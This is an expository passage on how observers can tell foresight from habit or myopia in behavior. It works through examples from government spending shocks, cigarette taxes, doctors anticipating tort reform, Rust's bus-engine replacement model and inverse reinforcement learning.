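Households that cannot borrow would also respond late, but only when they expect their income to rise. A household that expects a rise of 100 would like to borrow 95 and spend it now, but if no bank will lend, it has to wait for the rise. It can still save 95 before a fall. An observer could therefore distinguish habit from a borrowing limit by comparing households that expect a rise with households that expect a fall. Habit should slow both groups, whereas a borrowing limit should slow only those that expect a rise. National totals mix the two groups, so records for individual households would be more useful.

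### When the observer dates the news wrongly

In the table of the household facing a pay cut, consumption drops in year 0 and stays at the lower level. An observer who thought the household learned of the cut in year 1, when its pay fell, would compare year 0 with year 1 and conclude that it had not reacted. Misdating the news can also reverse the apparent sign of the response. If consumption drops by 4 when the news arrives and then recovers by 1 each quarter, an observer who starts measuring two quarters late will see it rise.

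Economists have long disputed whether government spending raises or lowers household consumption. In one theory, households know they will pay for a military buildup through taxes, so they feel poorer, consume less and work more. In many Keynesian models, the spending raises wages and employment, and consumption can rise with them. Ramey (2011), in *Identifying Government Spending Shocks*, showed that which side the evidence supports depends on when the economist thinks people learned of the spending.

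The standard method, which Olivier Blanchard and Roberto Perotti developed in 2002, forecasts government spending from its own past values and those of other variables, and treats the forecast errors as surprises. Consumption and real wages rise after these surprises. Ramey and Matthew Shapiro had devised an alternative that uses the dates when *Business Week* suddenly began to predict large increases in defense spending because of events abroad. After these dates, consumption and real wages fall.

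The Korean War shows why the methods disagree. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and by August *Business Week* was predicting that American defense spending would more than triple by the 1952 fiscal year. The standard method records a large surprise in the first quarter of 1951, although by then much of the public had known for months that the money was coming. In data from 1948 to 2008, the war dates Granger-caused the supposed surprises, but not the reverse. In data from 1981 on, professional economists' year-ahead forecasts also predicted the surprises.

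Ramey then moved her own dates to match the first large surprise in each buildup:

| Buildup | Date of the news | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Korean War | Third quarter of 1950 | First quarter of 1951 |
| Vietnam War | First quarter of 1965 | Third quarter of 1965 |
| After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | First quarter of 1980 | Fourth quarter of 1980 |
| After the attacks of 11 September 2001 | Third quarter of 2001 | Second quarter of 2003 |

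When Ramey used the later dates, consumption and real wages rose, as in the standard method. She used the same wars and the same data, and moved the dates by less than a year in three of the four cases. The comparison is not very precise, because there are only four episodes and her charts show 68% error bands, which she says have no theoretical justification. The working-paper version of *Identifying Government Spending Shocks* (Ramey, 2009) supports her result with a simulation. In an artificial economy where people foresee government spending several quarters ahead, an economist who dates the news wrongly can find that consumption rises when it actually falls.

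Ramey replaced the four dates with a more detailed measure. She read decades of *Business Week* and newspapers and estimated how each event changed the present value of expected government spending. For the third quarter of 1950, she put the change at $179 billion, or 63% of a year's national output. After such news, output rose and purchases of nondurable goods fell before government spending rose. Purchases of cars and other durable goods also fell, but spending on services rose. Each extra dollar of government spending raised output by $1.10 to $1.20 in data that include the Second World War, and by 60 to 80 cents in data that begin in 1947.

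Consumers had another reason to act early in 1950, when the Korean War began. They remembered the rationing of the Second World War and bought durable goods before it could return. An observer who saw purchases rise before the military buildup might think consumers were celebrating the boost to the economy, when they were afraid of shortages.

### The reply from users of the standard method

Blanchard and Perotti had also worried about anticipation. When they let future surprises affect the present, output responded more strongly, but they did not report what happened to consumption. Perotti later tested whether the OECD's forecasts of government spending predicted his surprises, and found that they mostly did not. He also objected that a few wars make a small sample. Jörn Tenhofen and Guntram Wolff found that consumption fell after increases in defense spending once they accounted for people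 foreseeing the increases.

Perotti's point about the sample is strong. Ramey's news series explains 41% of the variation in the growth of government spending from 1939 to 2008, but only about 4% from 1955 on, so her results depend heavily on the Second World War and Korea. Dating the news correctly does not settle the question either. Economists who extracted the news from the movements in the data that best predict later defense spending found that consumption rose, even though their series was strongly correlated with hers.

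Ramey also relies on work by Eric Leeper, Todd Walker and Shu-Chun Susan Yang on taxes that people foresee. They showed that the usual regressions cannot recover the news people received about future taxes when the economist has less information than the public.

An example with firms shows how this can happen. Let n(t) be the news in year t about a tax change two years away. A firm cuts its investment a little when it hears the news and more when the tax is only a year off, so the total cut is

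x(t) = 0.3n(t) + n(t−1).

An economist who sees only investment forecasts it from its own past and treats the error as new information. That error works out at

0.3n(t) + 0.91n(t−1) − 0.27n(t−2) + …

This year's news accounts for only 9% of its variance, and last year's news accounts for 83%. However long the record is, the economist will conclude that firms learned most of what they know a year later than they did.

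### Two explanations that fit the same records

When a was −0.5, a forward-looking household saved about 32% of every rise in its income. A household that never thinks about the future but habitually saves 32% of every rise would leave the same records. Neither household's saving would Granger-cause its income, because both save based only on what has already happened to income.

Sargent proved a more general version of this point in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (1976). If a model in which output depends on past money fits a record of money and output under a single policy, then so does a model in which output depends only on the part of past money that people had failed to predict. The two models make the same errors in every period, but only in the first can a central bank steady output by responding to it in a predictable way.

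The two models make different predictions when the policy changes. If a went from −0.5 to 0.5, so that each rise tended to bring another, the forward-looking household would borrow 91 for every 100 of extra income, while the household with the habit would still save 32. Sargent reports that he and Salih Neftci tried this kind of test on American data from after the Second World War and found that the Federal Reserve's rule for money had changed in 1965. They could reject the claim that the backward-looking equation stayed the same (p = 0.002), but not that the forward-looking one did (p = 0.062). Monthly data from 1919 to 1940, with a break after 1929, gave similar results. Sargent called this evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular". The forward-looking equation passed only narrowly, and Rudebusch's simulations suggest that such tests often miss real changes.

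*Identifying the Monetary Transmission Mechanism using Structural Breaks* (Beyer and Farmer, 2003) uses changes in policy to study the economy. If the rule for interest rates changes and the rest of the economy does not, the change helps to show how inflation and unemployment respond to policy. In American data from 1970 to 1999, Beyer and Farmer could attribute all the instability in their equations to the policy rule, but a change in that one rule could not show how unemployment and inflation affect each other. The method also requires knowing which part of the economy changed, and an observer of a single household would have to establish that too.

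### Asking people what they expect

All these tests rely on the assumption that people forecast rationally. Sargent (2008), in *Evolution and Intelligent Design*, explains that under this assumption everyone's beliefs match the true probabilities, so beliefs are no longer a separate part of the theory. He also describes economies where people are right about common events but can stay wrong about events they rarely see, much like the worshippers in Murcia.

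Economists can use surveys to check the assumption. In 2015 Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko examined American professional forecasts of inflation. When forecasters raised their average prediction by one point, inflation later came in about 1.2 points above the new prediction. This can happen even when forecasters each respond sensibly to different information, because their average prediction then moves too slowly. In 2020 Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer followed individual forecasters and found that, for most economic variables, those who raised their predictions tended to raise them too far, which is harder to reconcile with rational expectations.

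Ramey's record of defense news suggests another kind of error. From late 2001 to the end of 2007, she recorded ten changes in expected spending, all upward. Rational forecasters should not usually be surprised in the same direction ten times in a row. But this was one period of war, and she had to rely on her own judgment where sources conflicted.

Filip Rozsypal and Kathrin Schlafmann used household surveys to compare what people expected to earn with what they later earned, and concluded that people overestimate how long their present income will last. So someone having an unusually bad year will be too pessimistic about future income and will spend less than someone with accurate forecasts would. An observer who assumed rational expectations might mistake this low spending for caution or a preference for saving.

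The observer can avoid the mistake by comparing saving with what the household said it expected, not with what later happened. If a household expects a lasting pay cut of 100 and saves 95, its behavior fits the smoothing motive even if the cut never comes.

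## Smokers who respond to a tax before it starts

Knowing what people expect is not always enough to tell what they want. American states often pass a higher cigarette tax a month or more before it takes effect, so an observer can date both the news and the tax. If smokers cut down in between, they are looking ahead. But a smoker who is content to smoke may cut down just as much as one who wants to quit and keeps putting it off, and a government has very different reasons to tax each of them.

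### Rational addiction

Economists used to treat addiction as a habit, in which past smoking increases the desire to smoke now. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed that addicts also look ahead. According to their theory of rational addiction, people know that smoking today will harm them and make them want to smoke more later, and they smoke if the pleasure is worth both the price of cigarettes and these later effects.

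In a simple version, a smoker's satisfaction in year t, measured in money, is

a·c(t) − (b/2)c(t)² + g·c(t)c(t−1) − (h/2)c(t−1)² − p(t)c(t),

where c is the amount smoked and p is the price. The term with g makes smoking more enjoyable for someone who smoked last year, and the term with h is the harm from last year's smoking. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a person gives to next year's satisfaction relative to this year's. A smoker who plans ahead then chooses

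c(t) = [a − p(t) + g·c(t−1) + δg·c(t+1)] / (b + δh).

Smoking now makes next year's cigarettes more enjoyable, which matters only to someone who will be smoking next year. A smoker who expects to cut down later therefore has a reason to cut down now. For a smoker who ignores the future, δ is zero and the term in c(t+1) disappears.

Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested this with yearly cigarette sales and prices in the American states from 1955 to 1985. They regressed each year's sales per person on the current price and on sales in the years before and after, and took a positive coefficient on future sales as a sign of foresight. Unobserved factors that raise smoking in one year may also affect neighboring years, so they used only the part of past and future sales that past and future prices could predict.

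In one version of the estimates, reprinted in Gruber and Koszegi's *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2000), the coefficient was 0.418 on last year's sales and 0.135 on next year's, with standard errors of about 0.05. Both coefficients are positive, as the theory predicts, but their sizes fit less well. The ratio of the second to the first should equal the discount factor δ, and a ratio of 0.32 implies that smokers discount the future at about 210% a year. Becker and colleagues also found that a lasting price rise reduces smoking almost twice as much in the long run as in the short run.

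### The same test applied to milk

Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the test to foods that nobody considers addictive, and milk, eggs and oranges all appeared to be rationally addictive. According to *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox* (Dragone and Raggi, 2021), milk even seemed more addictive than cigarettes in Auld and Grootendorst's Canadian data.

Slow change can produce this result without any foresight. Suppose the price of milk never changes and nobody thinks about next year's milk. Tastes drift, so that consumption, measured from its average, follows

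u(t) = 0.9u(t−1) + e(t),

where e is unpredictable. Given the years on either side, the best estimate of this year's consumption is

[0.9/(1 + 0.9²)] × [u(t−1) + u(t+1)] = 0.497 × [u(t−1) + u(t+1)].

If milk consumption was high in the years before and after a given year, it was probably high in that year too. The regression therefore gives positive coefficients of about 0.5 each to last year's and next year's consumption. Because the two coefficients are equal, they imply a discount factor of 1, which is more plausible than the 0.32 estimated for cigarettes.

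Using prices to predict past and future consumption is meant to prevent this mistake, but it works only if tastes do not affect prices. If dairies charge more when demand is strong, next year's price contains information about this year's tastes. In simulations, Auld and Grootendorst found that false signs of addiction were likely if even a small part of the variation in prices arose this way, if consumption changed slowly enough, or if researchers used more predictors than they needed.

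Dragone and Raggi attribute the false result to the equation. Infinitely many paths of consumption satisfy it, and all but one eventually diverge. They solved for the stable path, which links present consumption to past consumption and to present and future prices, but not to future consumption. When they applied this solution to the same Canadian data, milk, eggs and oranges no longer looked addictive, but cigarettes still did. The solution still relies on consumers having some idea of later prices.

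It is doubtful that smokers respond to a cigarette tax a year before it starts. Gruber and Koszegi found that states passed only 8 of 160 tax changes between 1973 and 1996 at least a year ahead. They also extended the American data to 1997 and checked whether slow trends could explain the apparent foresight. Before they accounted for each state's own trend, a 10% higher price next year went with 2.5% lower sales this year. Afterward, the figure fell to 0.6%, which they could not distinguish from zero, while the response to the current price hardly changed. The original correlation may have arisen because states where smoking was already declining were more likely to raise their taxes.

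### Taxes that smokers knew about

Gruber and Koszegi therefore looked at the months between when a tax increase was passed and when it took effect. They found 68 increases with a gap of at least one full month, and the longest gap was seven months. Slow changes in a state's attitude to smoking should matter little over such a short time.

They also measured buying and smoking separately. Their sales figures came from monthly tax records for 1982 to 1996. For smoking, they used birth records from 1989 to 1996, which include the number of cigarettes each mother smoked. With about four million births a year, they could calculate an average for almost every state and month.

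By their estimates, once a state had passed an increase of 25 cents a pack (in 1982 prices), monthly sales rose by about 0.6 packs per person, or 6%, before the tax began, as smokers stocked up at the lower price. Over the same period, the mothers' smoking fell by about 4.5%.

In November 1988, California announced that its cigarette tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents in January. Sales went from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell back to about 6. An observer with only the sales figures and the date of the tax might wrongly think that a surge in smoking had led to the tax. Shops could have done some of the stockpiling, but in 10 of the 12 largest recent increases, states also taxed the stock that shops already held, which left them little reason to hoard.

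The fall in smoking still appeared under the checks that had overturned the yearly results. When each state had its own trend, the fall was about 80% as large and still statistically significant. Cigarette makers also did not seem to have raised prices early. For example, Alaska passed a 70-cent tax increase in May 1997 to take effect in October, and the price rose by only 4 cents in the third quarter and then by 88 cents in the fourth.

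This is much better evidence of foresight than a coefficient on next year's sales. Its main weakness is that it comes only from women who had just given birth. They smoked less than other smokers and may have had special reasons to quit. Some may also have become less willing to admit to smoking while a new tax was in the news, although Gruber and Koszegi found no rise in anti-smoking advertising in Boston newspapers before two Massachusetts tax increases.

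### A smoker who keeps postponing

Foresight does not imply that smokers are content with what they do. In Becker and Murphy's theory, a person's plans for next month still seem right when next month comes. Gruber and Koszegi kept the rest of the theory but let smokers give extra weight to the present. Such a smoker maximises

U(t) + β[δU(t+1) + δ²U(t+2) + …],

where U is satisfaction in each month and β is less than 1.

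Suppose smoking this month brings pleasure worth 10 and causes harm worth 12 next month. Ann has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1. She counts the harm as 8.4, which is less than the pleasure, so she smokes. When she thinks about smoking next month, she discounts both the pleasure and the harm by 0.7, to 7 and 8.4, and decides to quit then. But next month she faces the same choice and smokes again.

Ben has a β of 1 and a δ of 0.7. He also counts the harm as 8.4 and smokes. He values next month's pleasure at 7 and the resulting harm, two months away, at 5.9, so he plans to keep smoking and does.

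We can apply the earlier model of addiction to Ann and Ben, using months instead of years and ending it after next month. Both give next month's satisfaction a weight of 0.7, so Ann smokes as much as Ben in each month. If the government announces a tax for next month, both expect to smoke less then, and they cut down by the same amount now. But a month earlier, Ann would have wanted to smoke less this month than she does, while Ben would have chosen the amount he smokes.

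Over a longer period, these smokers' responses can differ. Gruber and Koszegi show that an observer could, in principle, tell them apart by comparing their responses to taxes one month and two months away. But Gruber and Koszegi's estimate for the whole period before a tax was only 2.3 times its standard error, too imprecise to divide into single months.

### What the tax should be

If smokers are like Ben, a tax should cover only the harm they do to other people, and anything more makes them worse off by their own standards. If they are like Ann, a higher tax can help them do what they already wanted to do. Gruber and Koszegi call the harm such smokers do to themselves an "internality".

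To estimate its size, they assumed that a cigarette takes seven minutes off a smoker's life and that a year of life is worth $100,000. A pack then costs its smoker about $27. They set β at 0.9 for a month, a milder bias than most experiments suggest, so smokers overlook about $2.70 of this cost. The best tax is lower than $2.70 a pack, because smokers who understand their own weakness already smoke a little less to make the next month easier.

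The extra tax came to between $0.29 and $2.53 a pack, depending on how quickly the effects of past smoking fade and how strongly past smoking increases present smoking. The lowest figure holds only if smokers adjust very slowly to a new price. In the data they adjusted quickly, so Gruber and Koszegi put the extra tax at a dollar or more, and perhaps closer to $1.50. It would be higher for smokers who do not realise that they will keep putting off quitting. These numbers depend on an assumed β, since it could not be estimated from the response to announced taxes.

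Other behavior reveals more about the goal. Ben has no use for a device that only makes smoking less pleasant or more expensive, but Ann might pay for one if she knew she would be tempted. Gruber and Koszegi cite smokers who bet with friends that they would quit, and study participants who tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit.

Someone who doesn't foresee the temptation would not want such a device either, but would predict their own behavior badly. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% of them had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, the ones who expected to quit were as likely to be smoking five years later as the ones who didn't expect to. This evidence favors Ann's kind of preferences, at least among the young. Gruber and Koszegi accept that it is not proof,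 because people might also fail to quit while they are learning how hard it is.

### When people respond in the "before" period

Early responses also cause problems for researchers who only want to measure a policy's effect. A common method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group affected by the policy with the change in an unaffected control group. It assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the policy, and that nobody responds before the policy starts (the no-anticipation assumption).

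Suppose two states each smoke 100 packs per quarter for every ten adults. One passes a tax at the start of the second quarter, to begin in the third. Smokers there cut down in two steps and also buy 12 extra packs before the price goes up:

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 (tax passed) | Quarter 3 (tax begins) | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control state, smoking and sales | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
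| Taxed state, smoking | 100 | 94 | 88 | 88 |
| Taxed state, sales | 100 | 106 | 76 | 88 |

The tax reduces smoking by 12. A researcher who averages the two quarters before it began and the two after finds that smoking fell from 97 to 88, a drop of 9, and that sales fell from 103 to 82, a drop of 21. The early response makes the tax's effect look too small in the smoking figures and too large in the sales figures.

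Leaving out the second quarter corrects the estimate for smoking. To correct the estimate for sales, the researcher must also leave out the third quarter, when smokers are using up the cigarettes they stockpiled. Choosing which quarters to leave out requires knowing when people heard about the tax and how long their stockpiles lasted.

The researcher also has to know that the early drop was a response to the tax. If smoking in the taxed state had already been declining by 6 packs a quarter for other reasons, it would have gone from 100 to 94 to 88 without the tax. The first three quarters therefore fit a tax effect of 12 packs and an effect of zero equally well. The fourth quarter helps distinguish them, because a steady decline would have continued to 82.

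### Doctors who arrive before the law changes

Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, faced this choice in data on American doctors from 1980 to 2001. Many states limited punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish outrageous conduct. The number of doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits began to rise several years before the limits took effect. Researchers usually conclude from such a pattern that the trend led states to pass the limits, or that something else caused both.

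Malani and Reif argue that doctors probably saw the limits coming. If states had acted because they were losing doctors, the number of doctors should have fallen beforehand, as it did before limits on total damages, but it rose. If business-friendly states attracted doctors for other reasons, the rise should have continued afterward, but it stopped. Most of the limits covered all industries, and public anger about cases outside medicine, including a $2.7 million award over spilled McDonald's coffee, had helped bring them about. Doctors could also have read about the plans. Pennsylvania's two largest newspapers mentioned "tort reform" in 84 articles in the four years before the state passed its limit in 1997.

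To include anticipation in the estimate, Malani and Reif assume that a limit expected next year has θ times the effect of one in force now, a limit expected in two years θ² times, and so on. Let y be the logarithm of doctors per person, and let d be 1 when a limit is in force and 0 otherwise. Leaving out some details, the infinite series reduces to

y(t) = θy(t+1) + bd(t) + noise,

and a permanent limit eventually raises y by b/(1 − θ).

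In the paper's preferred comparison, ignoring anticipation gave an estimated increase of 1.1% in the number of doctors. Adding separate terms for each of the four years before the law gave 1.5%. The equation above, using the number of doctors two or three years later to predict next year's number, gave 2.2% to 2.6%. For the 2.6% estimate, b is 0.007 and θ is 0.735, so about 1.9 percentage points of the increase had already occurred a year before the law.

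These estimates are fragile. The differences between them are not statistically significant, and the effect shrank to 0.3% when Malani and Reif used earlier doctor counts as predictors instead of later ones. The equation also has next year's outcome on the right-hand side, as in the test that made milk look addictive. Doctor counts change slowly, so a positive θ is weak evidence of foresight. Malani and Reif checked for lasting correlation in the errors and found none, but they say they have no clean test to separate anticipation from a difference that already existed. They base their case for anticipation on the history of the laws and the shape of the trend.

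An early response can also be the opposite of the later one. Malani and Reif mention landowners who killed endangered animals on their land before a law could stop them from building there. An observer might think the landowners hated the animals, but their goal was to keep the right to build.

Malani and Reif suggest that future studies ask people what they expect, or compare people who face the same change but learn of it at different times. If doctors who heard about a limit two years early moved sooner than doctors who heard just before it passed, a trend common to both groups could not explain the difference.

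## A manager who replaces bus engines before they fail

The smokers and doctors responded early to events that did happen, but a maintenance manager who replaces a bus engine before it fails is trying to prevent the failure. If he succeeds, the record contains a replacement but no breakdown. An observer who looked for causes only among earlier events would find a working engine and might conclude that the manager liked new engines or was careless with money.

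### Harold Zurcher's buses

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and had worked in bus maintenance there for more than 20 years. Zurcher supplied records on 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a repair diary. Rust's main estimates use 104 of these buses and 8,156 monthly observations. Engine replacements were rare. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) counts 45 buses with none, 58 with one and a single bus with two.

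Across the whole fleet, Zurcher replaced engines at an average of 216,000 miles, but the mileage ranged from about 82,000 to 387,000. When a part fails on an engine with few miles, it makes sense to fix the part. On an old engine, other parts will probably fail soon, so it may be cheaper to install a rebuilt engine. When a bus breaks down unexpectedly, the company pays for towing and repairs and loses passengers' goodwill. Rust had no data on breakdowns or on what each bus cost to run, so he had to infer these costs from Zurcher's choices.

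### This month's cost and later costs

Rust's model is an example of dynamic discrete choice, in which a person repeatedly picks from a few options and each choice affects the ones that follow. Every month Zurcher keeps an engine or replaces it. Let x be the mileage since the last replacement, c(x) the monthly running cost, including the expected cost of breakdowns, C the cost of a replacement and δ the discount factor. The values of the two options are

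keep(x) = −c(x) + δE[V(x′)]

replace = −C − c(0) + δE[V(x₀′)],

where x′ is next month's mileage if he keeps the engine and x₀′ is next month's mileage if he starts again from zero. V is the value of having an engine with a given mileage and choosing well from then on:

V(x) = E[max{keep(x) + e₀, replace + e₁}].

The terms e₀ and e₁ stand for things that Zurcher could see and Rust could not, such as a driver's report that the bus was running smoothly or a lack of space in the workshop. Without them, the model would have Zurcher replace every engine at the same mileage, which he plainly did not do. If they follow a convenient bell-like distribution, the chance of a replacement at mileage x is

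P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp[keep(x) − replace]).

Rust estimated the model in three stages. First, he divided mileage into steps of 5,000 and counted how fast the buses moved through them. Second, he guessed values for C and c(x), solved the equation for V, and calculated how probable Zurcher's actual decisions would be. A computer repeated this with new guesses until it found the values that made the decisions most probable. Third, he estimated all these numbers again together. For δ, he instead compared a far-sighted Zurcher, whose monthly δ was 0.9999, with a short-sighted one, whose δ was zero.

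### The estimated costs

Rust could infer costs from the choices only relative to the size of the unseen terms, so he converted the estimates into dollars using Zurcher's figure of $9,499 for a replacement on the newer buses. With a straight-line cost function, the far-sighted version implies that running costs on these buses rose by about $3.91 a month for every 5,000 miles, slightly more than the $3.75 in Rust's text. On buses from 1975 they rose by about $1.70. This difference explains why Zurcher replaced engines on the newer buses 57,600 miles earlier on average, even though each replacement cost about 25% more.

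In the short-sighted version, the manager ignores the future and replaces an engine only when doing so saves him enough this month, so old engines would have to be extremely expensive to run for him to behave the same way. By the same conversion, costs on the newer buses would have to rise by about $126 a month for every 5,000 miles. A bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would then cost about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine, compared with about $235 more in the far-sighted version.

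The far-sighted version also fitted the data better. If Zurcher had been short-sighted, a difference in fit as large as the one Rust found would arise by chance about 2.9% of the time for the newer buses and 5.3% for the 1975 buses. For all 104 buses together the figure was about 0.04%, but it is less trustworthy because Rust also found that the two groups had different costs. In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2023) found that the original program had rounded mileage the wrong way in months with a replacement, but correcting this changed the test results very little.

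The better fit depends on the straight-line cost function, however. Rust tried other shapes for all 104 buses, with these results (a number closer to zero means a better fit):

| Shape of the cost function | Far-sighted (δ = 0.9999) | Short-sighted (δ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −300.25 | −306.64 |
| Square root | −299.31 | −302.70 |
| Quadratic | −297.94 | −299.33 |
| Cubic | −296.52 | −296.41 |
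| Any shape | −261.64 | −261.64 |

As the shape becomes more flexible, the far-sighted version loses its advantage. Rust acknowledged in a footnote that the discount factor cannot be inferred without some prior knowledge of costs. He argued that he had such knowledge, because the costs implied by a δ of zero were implausibly large. Zurcher also told him that maintenance costs rose very slowly with mileage. When Rust showed him several curves for the monthly chance of a replacement, Zurcher picked ones that level off at 7% or 8% after 350,000 miles. The short-sighted curve keeps climbing, to more than 20% at 450,000 miles.

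This is good evidence that Zurcher looked ahead, but much of it comes from what he said rather than from when he replaced engines. It also doesn't show exactly how patient he was, since changing δ from 0.9999 to 0.98 hardly affected the fit. A dislike of risk might be another reason to replace engines early, and *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* (2024) extends the model to allow for it.

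### Two managers with the same record

*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows that an observer can pick any discount factor, any distribution for the unseen terms, and any present and future payoffs for one option, and exactly one set of payoffs for the other options will then reproduce the observed choices. So for any record a patient manager leaves, a manager with suitable payoffs and no interest in the future would have left the same one.

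In a small example, a company will sell a bus in two months at a price that does not depend on the engine. At the start of each month, the workshop quotes a price for a new engine, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. Until the sale, a new engine saves the extra cost of running the old one. The observer sees every quote and every decision the manager makes, but not the running costs.

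| | Patient manager | Impatient manager |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor δ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Extra cost of running the old engine, month 1 | $400 | $560 |
| Extra cost of running the old engine, month 2 | $400 | $400 |
| Highest quote accepted, month 1 | $720 | $720 |
| Highest quote accepted, month 2 | $400 | $400 |

In month 2 there is no future to consider, so both managers replace the engine if the quote is below $400. A manager who still has the old engine has a 40% chance of such a quote, which will be $200 on average, and a 60% chance of paying $400 in running costs, so he can expect to spend $320. Replacing the engine in month 1 avoids that expense and is worth 400 + 320 = $720 to the patient manager and 560 + 160 = $720 to the impatient one.

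The two managers make the same decision at every possible quote, so watching a thousand such buses would not distinguish them. Any other δ would fit equally well if the extra cost in month 1 were 720 − 320δ dollars. For a manager who ignores the future (δ = 0), that cost would be $720.

The observer could tell the patient manager from the impatient one with the company's fuel and repair bills, or with a good reason to believe that the old engine costs the same to run in both months. In the second case, the observer could use the $400 from month 2 to calculate δ as (720 − 400)/320 = 1. Knowing that the bus has a last month is not enough, as Magnac and Thesmar point out, because the observer also has to know how that month's payoffs relate to earlier ones. The observer could also tell the managers apart by an intervention. If the company announced in month 1 that it would sell the bus a month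 early, the patient manager would accept quotes only up to $400, while the impatient one would still accept quotes up to $560.

### Changes that affect only the future

The early sale works because it changes what a new engine is worth later without changing what it saves now. Economists look for natural situations like this. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describe one from Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people. In the data they discuss, patients paid 25% of their drug costs until their yearly spending reached $2,510, then the full price until it reached $5,726. A drug does a patient as much good at $2,400 of spending as at $1,000. If patients cut back as they approach $2,510, they are probably thinking about the higher price to come, because someone who ignored the future would cut back only after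 passing that point.

Such a comparison narrows down the discount factor but may not determine it. In one of Abbring and Daljord's numerical examples, the same choices fit a δ of either 0.34 or 0.95. A person may respond to a future change because it is large and they care a little about the future, or because it is small and they care a lot. The size of the change also depends on δ, since a patient person counts its effects in more distant periods.

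Zurcher's problem avoids this ambiguity because a replacement sets the mileage back to zero, whatever it was before. If an observer knew two mileages at which a bus cost the same to run, the difference in Zurcher's choices between them would generally give a single value for δ. But running costs probably rise with every mile, and Abbring and Daljord concede that assuming equal costs is questionable here. They also report that Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) could recover the discount factor by assuming a particular form for the payoffs. In Rust's table, though, the evidence of foresight depended on the form of the cost function.

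Liu and Lin (2026), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions*, use the passage of time instead. A firm repairs a machine under a contract that will end at some point, and a repair is worth less when there is less time left to benefit from it. The observer sees only part of the contract and knows nothing about what the machine will be worth afterward. Payoffs and rates of wear stay the same throughout. In their example, the firm repairs the machine with these probabilities:

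| Date | Machine in good condition | Worn machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.15% | 57.67% |
| 2 | 27.19% | 60.23% |
| 3 | 33.63% | 67.26% |

Let z₁ be the log odds of a repair at date 1 minus the log odds at date 2, for a machine in the same condition, and let z₂ be the same difference between dates 2 and 3. The immediate payoff of a repair cancels out of each difference. What remains is δ multiplied by a change in the machine's future value, so two dates fit any discount factor. A third date makes it possible to eliminate the unknown value:

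δ = z₁ / (dg + ρz₂).

Here d is how much a repair changes the chance that the machine will be worn next period, and ρ is how much wear today raises that chance if the firm does nothing. The observer calculates g from the repair probabilities at dates 2 and 3. With d = −0.20, ρ = 0.50, g = −0.102, z₁ = −0.106 and z₂ = −0.305, the discount factor is 0.80.

The method works only if choices change over time. If the firm repaired machines in a given condition equally often at every date, every discount factor would fit. This happens in Rust's model, where Zurcher has no final date and only mileage matters. The method also needs a lot of data. In one set of simulations with four conditions instead of two, the typical error in δ was still about 0.055 with a million independent histories, whereas Rust had data on 104 buses.

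### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists face the same problem when they want a machine to learn a task from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program computes which reward function would make observed behavior optimal or nearly so. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000 for tasks whose goals are hard to write down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that a leading version of the method produces the same formula for choice probabilities as the bus study. In Rust's model, the random part of behavior comes from information that the observer lacks, whereas in this version of inverse reinforcement learning it comes from the person's preference for varying their actions.

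Ng and Russell noticed that a reward of zero in every situation fits any behavior, because no action is then better than another. They proposed choosing a reward under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. This method selects a reward, but the behavior provides no reason to think that it is the person's real goal.

Less trivial rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. Suppose a manager with a δ of 0.9 gets a $900 bonus whenever he ends a month with a new engine, and pays a $1,000 fee whenever he begins a month with one. Replacing an engine now earns him $900, but he will owe $1,000 next month, which is equivalent to $900 for him today. The bonus and fee cancel, so he replaces engines exactly when he would have without either. An observer could assume that he strongly likes fitting new engines and still predict every decision correctly.

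In general, let s be the present situation, s′ the next one and Φ any function that assigns a number to each situation. Replacing the reward r with

r′ = r + δΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

leaves the best plan unchanged. In the example, Φ is 1,000 for a new engine and zero for an old one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the converse as a theorem. If the observer knows δ and how each action affects the next situation, and the person chooses by the kind of formula that Rust used, behavior fixes the reward except for a change of this form. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of situations and actions.

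This ambiguity does no harm as long as nothing else changes, because all the rewards that remain possible predict the same behavior. It may matter little to a program that recommends routes on familiar roads. Rawat and Rust describe one that Google trained on 110 million trips, which improved the quality of its routes by 16% to 24%. The ambiguity matters more to anyone who wants to know what a person will do under new conditions, or which outcome would be better for that person.

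### The same person under different conditions

New conditions can also resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the bus company may now close at any time, which lowers the manager's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5. The $1,000 fee due next month is then equivalent to only $500 today, while the bonus is still $900. If he has both the bonus and the fee, he has $400 more reason to replace the engine than a manager who has neither. An observer who saw him before and after the change could tell which rewards he faced.

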